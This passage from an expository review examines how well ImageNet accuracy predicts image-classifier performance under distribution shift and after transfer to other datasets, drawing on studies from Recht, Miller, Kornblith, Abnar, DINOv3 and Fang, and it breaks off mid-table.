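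The main exception was training on more data. Among networks better than ResNet-50, those that did unusually well on the new photographs had been trained on far more images than ImageNet contains. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes scored 2.1 points above the line, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. These gains are small for up to a thousand times more data, and they were not reliable, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same JFT images as Noisy Student scored 0.2 points below the line.

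Extra training data probably doesn't help through quantity alone. When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, or to 125 classes, accuracy fell but the networks stayed on the same line. They concluded that the variety of the extra data mattered, though they could not say exactly what kind.

### How far the line extends

John Miller and colleagues tested in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) whether such lines also appear outside ImageNet and its replicas. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks, and ran more than 100,000 evaluations. They compared accuracy on each dataset's own test images with accuracy on a shifted version, with both accuracies on the probit scale.

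| Training images | Shifted test images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

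Changing the settings, the length of training or the share of training images used (from 1% to 80%) moved a model along its line but not off it. Only the ImageNet row is direct evidence about ImageNet scores. The other rows show that a line between a benchmark and a shifted copy of it is common, so ImageNet's line is less likely to be an accident of how Recht and colleagues built their copy.

Miller and colleagues also give a simple model that produces such lines. An image is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Each class follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every direction, centred at m for one class and −m for the other. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers, using a weight vector w of length 1, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is Φ(w·m/σ), so the probit of its accuracy is w·m/σ.

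Now let the images shift. The centre becomes a·m + b·Δ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes c·σ. The probit of the new accuracy is

(a·w·m + b·w·Δ)/(c·σ) = (a/c) × (old probit) + (b/(c·σ)) × (w·Δ).

The last term differs between classifiers but is nearly always tiny, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to any direction fixed beforehand. Typically, w·Δ is about 1/√d, or 0.003 for d = 100,000. All classifiers therefore lie close to one line with slope a/c. With a = 0.7 and c = 1, for example, accuracies of 80% and 95% become 72.2% and 87.5%.

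The argument assumes that the classifier was trained without any information about Δ. Varied pretraining pictures may already include something like the shift, so w·Δ need not be tiny and the network can rise above the line. This is consistent with the wildlife camera results, where networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. On the satellite images, pretraining raised accuracy, but the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet helps a network handle changes in viewpoint, which is useful when the camera moves but not when every picture is taken from directly overhead.

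### Where the line fails

In the same model, two classifiers with equal accuracy can lose different amounts of it when noise is added. Suppose one relies on a feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the other on a feature with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Both get Φ(2) = 97.7% right. When noise with standard deviation 1 is added to both features, the first classifier falls to Φ(2/√2) = 92.1%, while the second falls to 57.9%, little better than guessing. Noise that is equally strong in every direction hurts the second classifier more because its feature varied less to begin with.

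Miller and colleagues found this in practice. The line explained only 44% of the variation when they added such noise to CIFAR-10's test images, but 93% when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

Among the datasets tested, Camelyon17 showed the weakest linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new sources of images. Its task is to detect tumours in breast tissue slides, and the test slides come from a new hospital with different staining and imaging. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new one. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make the relationship any more linear.

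Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17 and found that accuracy on the new hospital can fall as accuracy on the familiar hospitals rises. They took ten networks of the same design, trained from different random starts, and retrained only the last layer of each many times, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern became obvious when they used a training method that pushes classifiers to rely on different features, because the accuracies then varied much more widely.

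Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the downward trends because of the models they compared. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes through the training data, the trends disappeared, and the plot showed a vertical streak like the one an earlier large study had reported. They also found downward trends, to some extent, on four of five further datasets, one of them a collection of scientific papers rather than images.

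Such a trade-off arises when a cue helps on one set and misleads on the other. If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the familiar pictures, and the new pictures swap the backgrounds, then relying more on the background raises accuracy on the familiar pictures and lowers it on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that weaker conditions, noisy training data together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the relation between the two accuracies negative. They also proved a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers.

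ImageNet has noisy labels, but none of these reversals involves ImageNet networks tested on new photographs of ImageNet's classes. On such photographs, the line has held up well across architectures of very different strength. The reversals matter more for choosing among versions of one network that differ by a fraction of a point on the validation set, where the version with the best ImageNet score may not score best on other pictures. The fine-tuning results of Andreassen and colleagues also suggest this, since their pretrained networks lost their advantage over the line as training on ImageNet continued.

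How a test set is built can also make its scores rise nonlinearly with ImageNet accuracy. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each additional ImageNet point came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This steep rise is weak evidence about progress in general, because the makers of ImageNet-A chose the photographs to defeat one particular network.

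### Household photographs from around the world

Accuracy on another dataset can rise linearly with ImageNet accuracy and still rise slowly. *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 98 models on two sets of household photographs that people around the world took and labelled themselves. DollarStreet has 38,000 images from 54 countries in 96 classes, and GeoDE has 61,000 images from six regions in 40 classes. To test ImageNet networks on them, the team matched the household classes to ImageNet classes.

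The table gives the slope of accuracy on each test set against ImageNet accuracy, with both measured in percentage points. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

| Test set | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| DollarStreet | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1.37 | 0.75 |
| ObjectNet | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.50 | 0.74 |

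The slope of 0.53 means that gains on DollarStreet were about half as large as on ImageNet, a ratio of about 1.9. The abstract by Richards and colleagues gives this ratio as 2.5, but that figure compares DollarStreet with the other shifted test sets. The models include CLIP and others trained on web images, so the steep slopes on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R reflect extra training data as well as better architectures.

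Part of DollarStreet's low slope may come from measuring accuracy in percentage points. Accuracies on DollarStreet are low (23.5% for one vision transformer), and a network's improvement adds few percentage points when accuracy is near zero. If a test set were harder than ImageNet by 1.6 on the probit scale for every network, networks with 55% and 87% on ImageNet would score 7.0% and 31.8% on it. That is a slope of about 0.8, even though all progress on the probit scale carried over. DollarStreet's slope of 0.53 is still well below that.

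Over the whole range of models, accuracy rose by 33.5 points on GeoDE, 18.9 on DollarStreet and 37.7 on ImageNetV2. Richards and colleagues describe the shortfall in progress as consistent across GeoDE and DollarStreet. This holds when they are compared with ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, where the average gain was 62.8 points, but the gain on GeoDE was only 4.2 points smaller than on ImageNetV2.

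The regional gaps differ in the same way. On DollarStreet, accuracy rose almost twice as fast on European pictures as on African ones, and the gap between them grew from 5.4 points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest. Some growth was inevitable, because a model with low accuracy everywhere can't have a large gap. Much of it also came early, since the ResNets already had an average gap of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, accuracy rose at similar rates in the two regions. The gap averaged 5.0 points for ResNets and was 6.5 for the best CLIP model, so better ImageNet scores neither widened the gap much there nor narrowed it.

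Larger models and larger training sets did not shrink the gaps, and of the standard methods for making networks more robust, only one reduced the gap on both datasets, by less than two points each. Retraining just the last layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet images worked much better:

| | DollarStreet accuracy | GeoDE accuracy | DollarStreet gap | GeoDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 23.5% | 65.4% | 17.1 points | 4.9 points |
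| After retraining | 76.8% | 77.0% | 5.5 points | 1.6 points |

The network's features evidently already contained much of the information the task required, but the network lacked a good way of mapping them to household classes. This suggests that part of the low DollarStreet accuracy comes from the imperfect match between those classes and ImageNet's. Accuracy also improved on GeoDE, whose images the network had not seen, so retraining did more than adapt the last layer to DollarStreet's peculiarities.

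The choice of training images may therefore matter more than their number. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 10 billion parameters on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram images from 192 countries, without labels. They reported that it was fairer and coped better with distribution shifts than networks trained on ImageNet. It was also far larger than those networks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of images alone.

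### Networks that have seen the web

The small gains that Taori and colleagues saw from extra data became much larger with CLIP. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the household study, lists published accuracies for a large CLIP model of 76.2% on ImageNet, 70.1% on ImageNetV2 and 72.3% on ObjectNet. ResNet-50 has almost the same ImageNet accuracy but scores 63.3% on ImageNetV2, close to what the line predicts, so CLIP's effective robustness there is about six points. CLIP's accuracy on ObjectNet is only four points below its accuracy on ImageNet, whereas networks trained on ImageNet had fallen by 40 to 45 points. The ImageNet figure covers all 1,000 classes and ObjectNet shares only 113 of them, but this could hardly explain such a large difference.

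These scores may reflect robustness, or CLIP's training data may have included similar pictures, which would make the shifted sets less of a shift for it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, make the second argument about ImageNet-C, a standard test set that adds blur, noise, fog and similar distortions to ImageNet's validation images. They easily found pictures with the same distortions in LAION-400M, and they cite evidence that collections of images in particular styles also overlap with it. A high score on such a set is weak evidence of how well a web-trained network handles unfamiliar kinds of images.

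They therefore designed six distortions that almost never occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They applied each distortion at five strengths to validation images from 285 ImageNet classes, grouped into 16 broad categories such as bird, boat and chair. By a standard measure of the distance between sets of images, the distorted images are about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

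Web-trained networks that score nearly the same on older test sets differ widely on LAION-C. For nine networks pretrained on two billion LAION images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on other shifted test sets. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people on the distorted images in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best person. Some web-trained networks can evidently handle distortions they are unlikely to have seen in training, so their good scores on older sets may not be due only to familiarity with similar images.

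LAION-C alters ImageNet's own pictures, though, so it does not test how these networks do on photographs from a new source. ObjectNet gives better evidence on this than ImageNet-C or the sketches. Workers took its photographs specially for the test, so CLIP is much less likely to have learned from pictures like them.

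## Retraining ImageNet networks on other benchmark datasets

People most often use ImageNet networks for other recognition tasks, such as identifying aircraft models or dishes of food. Tests on new photographs of ImageNet's own classes don't cover this use. Those who reuse networks this way had long assumed that a higher ImageNet score meant a better starting point. Kornblith and colleagues were the first to test this systematically across architectures.

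### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

"Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?" studies 16 convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across an image. The researchers trained the networks on ImageNet, where accuracy ranged from 71.6% for MobileNet v2 to 80.8% for NASNet-A Large. They then applied each network to 12 smaller datasets. Four contain everyday objects, six require finer distinctions between kinds of food, birds, cars, aircraft, pets or flowers, one contains scenes, and one contains textures. The training sets range from 2,040 images of flowers to 75,750 of food.

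The team trained every network in three ways on every dataset. They fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on the network's frozen features. They also fine-tuned the network for 20,000 steps, searching each time for the best learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Finally, they trained the network from scratch with nearly the same procedure as for fine-tuning.

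| Training | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Four weakest networks | Four strongest networks | Slope in points | Slope in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 0.99 | 0.99 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.97 | 83.5% | 87.1% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| From scratch | 0.55 | 0.59 | 75.1% | 77.8% | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The two published correlations are between a network's log odds on ImageNet and its log odds averaged over the 12 datasets. The other columns are calculated from the published accuracies and compare the four networks with the lowest ImageNet accuracy (72.8% on average) with the four with the highest (80.1%).

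ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after fine-tuning have a correlation of 0.96, but a gain of one percentage point on ImageNet went with a gain of only half a point on the other datasets. Most of that gap arises because fine-tuned networks already score above 90% on several of the datasets, which leaves little room for improvement in percentage points. The odds of a correct classification on ImageNet are about 1.50 times as high for the four strongest networks as for the four weakest. On the other datasets, this ratio is 1.44 after fine-tuning, 1.47 with frozen features, and only 1.22 with training from scratch. In log odds, nearly all of the ImageNet progress among these networks carried over when they started from their ImageNet weights, and about half when they were trained from scratch.

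Copies of ImageNet pictures in the other datasets could have inflated these results. Kornblith and colleagues searched for them and found few, except in the training images of the pets dataset, where 6% were duplicates. On CIFAR-10, removing the duplicates from the test set changed the best network's accuracy by 0.02 points.

### Averages and training recipes

A correlation of 0.99 is unusual for real data, and it arises partly because the results are averaged over 12 datasets. A network may do unexpectedly well on cars and unexpectedly badly on flowers, but averaging largely cancels these differences. On Stanford Cars alone, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy after fine-tuning is only about 0.5 when accuracy is measured in percentage points. NASNet-A Large, the best network on ImageNet, came twelfth of 16 on Stanford Cars, behind a MobileNet that it beat by more than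 eight percentage points on ImageNet. The relationship is therefore likely to be much looser on a single dataset than the 0.99 correlation suggests.

The other choice was to train all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same recipe. When Kornblith and colleagues used the checkpoints that the networks' makers had published, the correlation for frozen features fell to 0.37, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The published checkpoints differed in four training choices:

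- Label smoothing tells the network to aim for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class.
- Dropout switches off a random part of the features at each training step.
- An auxiliary classifier is an extra output attached partway through the network.
- Some recipes left out a scaling parameter in batch normalisation, a step that standardises the signals between layers.

These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point for the Inception networks studied in detail. Their combined effect on frozen features was about as large as the difference between the worst and best of the 16 networks. Label smoothing and dropout are regularisers, which give up some accuracy on the training images to gain accuracy on new ones. NASNet-A Large reached 82.5% on ImageNet with its regularisers and 80.8% without them, a larger gain than the Inception networks saw. Part of its lead on the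 leaderboard therefore came from settings that made its features worse for other tasks.

Fine-tuning largely undid the harm from the training recipe because it updates the affected weights. But ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to how well a downloaded checkpoint's frozen features would work on other datasets, unless the models being compared were trained with the same recipe.

### What the ImageNet weights add

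When networks were trained from scratch, the correlation between their accuracy on ImageNet and on the other datasets was weak overall, but it differed between small and large datasets. It was 0.29 on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, which is indistinguishable from zero with 16 networks, and 0.86 on the five larger ones. Inception-ResNet v2 is 6.7 points more accurate on ImageNet than the older Inception v1. Trained from scratch, it was 3.9 points more accurate on the food dataset, which has 75,750 training images, but 2.2 points less accurate on the pets dataset, which has 3,680.

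Kornblith and colleagues suggest that an ImageNet score reflects both how well an architecture's built-in assumptions suit images and how much the network can learn. How much it can learn matters less when there is little training data. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images, so a fairer test of architectures needs a dataset of similar size, such as the later ImageNot.

Fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet gave higher accuracy than training them from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, but the size of the gain varied widely. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, Inception v4 reached 75.4% when trained from scratch and 94.9% when fine-tuned. Its gains were much smaller on Stanford Cars (92.7% to 93.3%) and FGVC Aircraft (88.8% to 89.0%).

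ImageNet contains more car photographs than Stanford Cars does (12,455 against 8,144), so a shortage of relevant pictures can't explain the small gain on cars. But ImageNet sorts its cars into only ten broad classes, such as "sports car", while Stanford Cars has 196 classes defined by make, model and year. A network can do well on ImageNet without learning to tell one model year from the next. By contrast, most breeds in the pets dataset are ImageNet classes, and fine-tuning there raised Inception v4's accuracy from 81.2% to 93.7%.

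With enough training data, the benefit shrank further. On Aircraft, training from scratch caught up with fine-tuning at just 16 images per class. Fine-tuning still saved time. To get close to their best accuracy, networks needed on average 26 passes through the data when they started from ImageNet weights and 444 when they didn't.

So architectures that did well on ImageNet also did well on the car and aircraft datasets, even though starting from ImageNet weights helped little. Inception v4, one of the three best networks on ImageNet, was the best on both datasets whether or not it started from ImageNet weights.

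### Better on ImageNet, worse elsewhere

The harm from regularisers led Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) to run a more controlled experiment. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, they kept the architecture fixed and varied the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The usual choice for classification, softmax cross-entropy, penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The team compared it with eight alternatives, training eight ResNet-50s with each of the nine losses. The table shows five of them, with accuracies in per cent.

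| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Food, frozen features | Eight datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 74.6 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 73.4 | 86.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 62.0 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 39.8 | 85.6 |

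Every alternative loss scored higher on ImageNet than the standard loss, and all but squared error did so by a statistically significant margin. With frozen features, the standard loss still gave the best or nearly the best results on most of the eight datasets tested. After fine-tuning, the choice of loss made little difference, and the best alternative's average was only 0.2 points above the standard loss's.

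The explanation lies in how tightly the networks pack each class together. Represent every image by the numbers in the next-to-last layer, and measure the distance between two images as one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. Class separation is then

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance between all images).

With the standard loss, R² is 0.349, so two images of the same class are on average about 65% as far apart as two images chosen at random. This relative distance is 36% with cosine softmax and about 16% with squared error. Placing images of the same class close together helps separate them from other classes, but it also removes differences between them. If all sports cars end up in nearly the same place, a linear classifier has little information left to tell their makes apart.

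The team also varied separation directly by adjusting the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising the temperature from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% but lowered accuracy on Cars from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising it to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy unchanged but lowered accuracy on Cars to 25.7%. ImageNet accuracy can thus stay constant while the features become much less useful for other tasks.

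On the pets dataset, slightly more separation between classes helped, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds correspond directly to ImageNet classes. The networks had overfitted, in a sense, to the choice of 1,000 classes rather than to particular pictures. This also fits the finding that networks trained with different losses differed much less on new photographs of ImageNet's own classes, even ones unlike the training pictures, than they did on other tasks.

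Fine-tuning hides the effect because the loss mainly changes the last third of the network. Fine-tuning rewrites those layers anyway.

A network with lower ImageNet accuracy can also do better on other datasets. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained to withstand tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. Each training step alters the images, by at most ε, in the way that most increases the network's loss. Despite their lower ImageNet accuracy, the robust networks matched or beat ordinary ones across 12 datasets, both with frozen features and after fine-tuning.

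The robust networks had their largest gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. With frozen features, they scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.3% for ordinary networks. After fine-tuning, they led by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and at most 1.4 points on any other dataset.

The gains from robustness with frozen features partly depend on weak baselines. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Kornblith and colleagues trained in 2018 scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.5% on Cars with frozen features, while the ordinary networks of Salman and colleagues scored 81.3% and 44.5%. Even the robust networks of Salman and colleagues reached only 51.4% on Cars. On some datasets, differences in how the two teams trained the networks and fitted the classifiers evidently mattered as much as robustness. The results after fine-tuning, and on CIFAR, are more reliable.

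ImageNet accuracy still matters for robust networks. Salman and colleagues trained six architectures with the same large ε and found that ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy, compared with 79% for standard networks. ImageNet accuracy is misleading only when comparing networks trained by different methods. For example, a robust network with 66.1% accuracy on ImageNet reached 98.7% on CIFAR-10, while a standard one with 77.3% reached 97.5%.

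They offer a partial explanation for why small pictures benefit most. Enlarging a 32-pixel picture to ImageNet's size turns each original pixel into a block. This makes the differences between classes coarse enough that a network can still detect them even if it ignores small changes. When the team shrank the pictures in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, ε had almost exactly the same effect on the other datasets as on CIFAR.

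### Very large pre-training runs

All these networks learned from the 1,000-class ImageNet. Google's researchers had meanwhile moved to much larger datasets, hoping that gains on one of them would carry over to all other tasks. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training*, Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) examined more than 4,800 experiments to test this. Some networks had learned from JFT, Google's dataset of 300 million images in 18,000 classes, and others from the full ImageNet database, known as ImageNet-21K. The networks had between ten million and ten billion parameters, and most were vision transformers or MLP-Mixers, two newer architectures that cut an image into patches and combine information across them.

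This study's horizontal axis shows accuracy on JFT or ImageNet-21K, which the paper calls upstream accuracy. The 1,000-class ImageNet is one of more than 20 downstream tasks, which also include classifying cars, pets, satellite pictures and tissue samples, and counting objects in computer-generated scenes. In the main experiments, the team froze the network and trained a linear classifier on one to 25 examples per class. The results therefore bear on whether progress on a huge dataset carries over to ImageNet and other tasks, but they do not directly measure how accuracy on other tasks changes when accuracy on the 1,000 classes rises.

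For most tasks, downstream accuracy rose with upstream accuracy and then levelled off. Abnar and colleagues describe the relation with the formula

e_DS = k × (e_US)^α + e_IR,

where e_US is the upstream error (one minus accuracy), e_DS is the downstream error, and k and α are constants fitted for each task. The last term, e_IR, is the irreducible error, the part that would remain even if the network made no upstream mistakes. The ceiling on downstream accuracy is then 1 − e_IR.

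Two invented tasks illustrate the formula. Task A has k = 0.8, α = 1 and e_IR = 0.05, and task B has k = 0.5, α = 3 and e_IR = 0.2. At 50% upstream accuracy, the error on B is 0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.2 = 0.2625.

| Upstream accuracy | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39.0% | 62.9% |
| 40% | 47.0% | 69.2% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 73.8% |
| 60% | 63.0% | 76.8% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 80.0% |

On task A, each upstream point adds 0.8 points, up to a ceiling of 95%. On task B, the gain from ten more upstream points falls from 6.3 to 4.6 to 3.0, and the last 40 upstream points together add only 3.2. The slope is k × α × (e_US)^(α − 1), so returns fall in percentage points only if α is above 1, even when the ceiling is below 100%.

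In the controlled experiments, accuracy on ImageNet as a downstream task rose in a nearly straight line with accuracy on the pretraining task. The curves for Cars and Caltech-101 flattened gradually, while those for colorectal cancer tissue images and aerial photographs of land use levelled off early. Abnar and colleagues found the same flattening after converting the accuracies to log odds, so scores bunching near 100% don't fully explain it.

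They fitted the formula to the best downstream accuracy achievable at each level of upstream accuracy, whether by one network or a random mix of two. If one network has 40% upstream and 70% downstream accuracy and another has 50% and 74%, picking between them by coin flip for each image gives 45% and 72%. Changing the odds gives any point on the straight line between them, so the upper edge of all such lines is the best downstream accuracy the collection can achieve. Fitting this edge predicted new results about ten times more accurately than fitting all the points, since badly tuned networks no longer pulled the curve down.

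The team tested those predictions only over a narrow range, however, fitting curves to results with up to 45% upstream accuracy and checking them between 45% and 50%. Each ceiling is the value predicted at 100%, far beyond any network in the study. The team also acknowledges that upstream error cannot reach zero, because some labels are ambiguous. The flattening within the observed range is well supported, but the exact height of each ceiling is much less certain.

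### Why the ceilings differ

Abnar and colleagues found that the ceiling on downstream accuracy changed with the pre-training dataset and, for most tasks, was lower when the classifier had fewer examples. If the ceiling came only from bad labels in the downstream dataset, it would not depend on how the network was trained. The ceiling therefore depends on the relation between the pre-training and downstream datasets as well as on the downstream task.

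The researchers fitted classifiers to the features from every layer of a vision transformer pre-trained on JFT. The last layers gave the best results for ImageNet, which resembles JFT. For the tissue images, layers 5 and 6 did better than the last layer, and for the aerial photographs, removing the upper layers gave equal or better results. Early layers detect general patterns such as edges and textures, and later layers combine them into features suited to the pre-training classes. Once the general patterns are good enough for the tissue images, improving the later layers raises accuracy on JFT but not on the tissue images.

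Newer work also finds that a network's final output does not always provide the best features for classification. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) fitted classifiers for 18 datasets to features from a vision transformer with 307 million parameters. Features from a step inside the last layer gave an average accuracy of 68.2%, against 66.0% for the layer's output. On Food-101 the difference was more than seven points. Comparing networks using only their final outputs can therefore understate how much some of them have learned.

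Abnar and colleagues also looked for cases in which raising downstream accuracy requires lowering upstream accuracy. They increased the weight decay on the head, the last layer, which turns features into class predictions and is discarded in transfer. Past a certain point, JFT accuracy fell but accuracy on several downstream tasks kept rising. Their measurements suggest that constraining the head forces the layers below it, which are kept, to store more of the information. The best setting differed from task to task, so no single checkpoint was best for all of them.

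This resembles the finding on loss functions, where the choice that raised the pre-training score also harmed the layer used for transfer. But Abnar and colleagues disagree with Kornblith and colleagues on the general pattern. The networks in the 2018 study fell close to a straight line in log odds, and Abnar and colleagues suspect this was because they covered a narrow range of accuracies. That is plausible, since a short piece of a curve looks straight. The two studies also differ in pre-training data, architectures, number of downstream examples and how carefully they equalised training recipes, and no experiment has separated these possible causes.

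In the large study by Abnar and colleagues, the networks that did best on ImageNet were also close to the best on several other downstream tasks, though not all, and the gap narrowed as upstream accuracy rose. The study still advises against judging large pre-training runs by one downstream task, because that task usually resembles the pre-training data.

### Recent networks

*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) still cites the strong correlation found in 2018 between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other datasets as the standard result for ImageNet-trained networks. It also cites evidence that simpler networks can beat leading ImageNet networks on some medical images. But many of the networks people now reuse were trained on captioned web images or unlabelled images, so the networks in use no longer share a training recipe, as those in the 2018 comparison did.

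*LOVM* (Zohar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well ImageNet accuracy predicts which vision-language models do best on other datasets. These models match pictures with text, as CLIP does, and can classify images without further training. The study ran 35 of them on 23 datasets, including retina scans, satellite pictures, house numbers and object counting. Of the five models with the highest ImageNet accuracy, about half were among the best five on each dataset, compared with the one in seven expected by chance. Kendall's tau for the order within the top five was only about 0.18, so ImageNet accuracy helped to shortlist models but was little help in ranking the ones on the shortlist.

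*DINOv3* (2025), which introduces a network that Meta trained on unlabelled images, allows a similar check for frozen features. It reports the accuracy of nine strong networks on ImageNet and other datasets, with a linear classifier trained on each dataset. The 12 smaller datasets are much like the 2018 set, Places205 contains scenes, and iNaturalist 2021 contains photographs of plant and animal species. Accuracies are in per cent, and the correlations in the last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

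| Network | ImageNet | 12 smaller datasets | Places205 | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 94.5 | 71.3 | 87.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 93.7 | 70.5 | 82.7 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 89.8 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 88.0 | 93.9 | 70.2 | 83.7 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 92.9 | 70.7 | 83.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 92.9 | 71.1 | 83.5 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 92.6 | 68.2 | 86.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 90.2 | 69.6 | 74.1 |
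| Franca | 84.8 | 87.7 | 64.6 | 70.6 |
| *r* with ImageNet, all nine | | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| *r* with ImageNet, top seven | | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

Across all nine networks, ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the 12 smaller datasets are correlated almost as strongly as in 2018. The correlations for the other two datasets depend heavily on the two weakest networks. Without those networks, ImageNet accuracy hardly predicts iNaturalist accuracy. For example, SigLIP 2 leads DINOv3 by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trails it by 7.1 on iNaturalist. Seven networks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the 7.1-point gap is too large to be noise.

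The network in *Xray-Visual Models* has the same ImageNet accuracy as the Perception Encoder but scores 1.5 points higher at classifying videos from the Kinetics dataset. Both networks already score so high on ImageNet that there is little room left for a difference between them to show.

The differences grow when the task is less like classification. *DINOv3* also tests whether a network can find other photographs of the same Oxford landmark, by ranking pictures by the similarity of their features. DINOv2 scores 58.2 out of 100 on this test and the Perception Encoder scores 32.7, although DINOv2 scores two points lower on ImageNet.

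## Retraining on datasets collected for practical use

All 12 datasets in the 2018 comparison by Kornblith and colleagues contain pictures from the web, like ImageNet. The strong correlations in that study may therefore show only that progress on one collection of web photographs carries over to others. People who build classifiers for clinics, farms or nature reserves work with pictures taken for the purpose with retinal cameras, microscopes or satellites. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt ran a similar experiment on six datasets of such pictures in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023).

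The datasets were chosen to have images not scraped from the web, labels assembled by experts for a real application, and well-tuned earlier results for comparison. Four of them come from popular Kaggle contests.

- The camera-trap images come from motion-triggered cameras and show 15 kinds of animal, often at odd angles. The test images come from the same locations as the training images.
- The eye-disease images are photographs of the retina that clinicians graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy.
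- The protein images are microscope pictures with 28 possible labels, several of which may apply at once.
- The melanoma images show skin lesions, and the task is to say whether each is malignant.
- The cassava images show leaves that are healthy or have one of four diseases. People took them with an inexpensive camera.
- The satellite images show ten kinds of land use and land cover.

The 19 networks range from AlexNet, with 56.5% accuracy on ImageNet, to EfficientNet B4, with 83.4%, and include three vision transformers. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned every network from published ImageNet weights on every dataset, trying 60 combinations of optimiser, learning rate and weight decay. They kept each network's best score on each dataset, so a poor choice of settings is unlikely to explain a weak result.

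Early progress on ImageNet carried over well. From AlexNet to VGG-13, a 2014 design, accuracy rose by 15.1 points on ImageNet, 11.5 on the camera traps and 6.4 on cassava. After VGG, the gains on the camera traps and cassava nearly stopped. The table gives the correlation and slope for the 14 networks that score above 70% on ImageNet, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Dataset | Training images | Score | Pearson's r | Slope |
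|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 14,071 | Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.11 |
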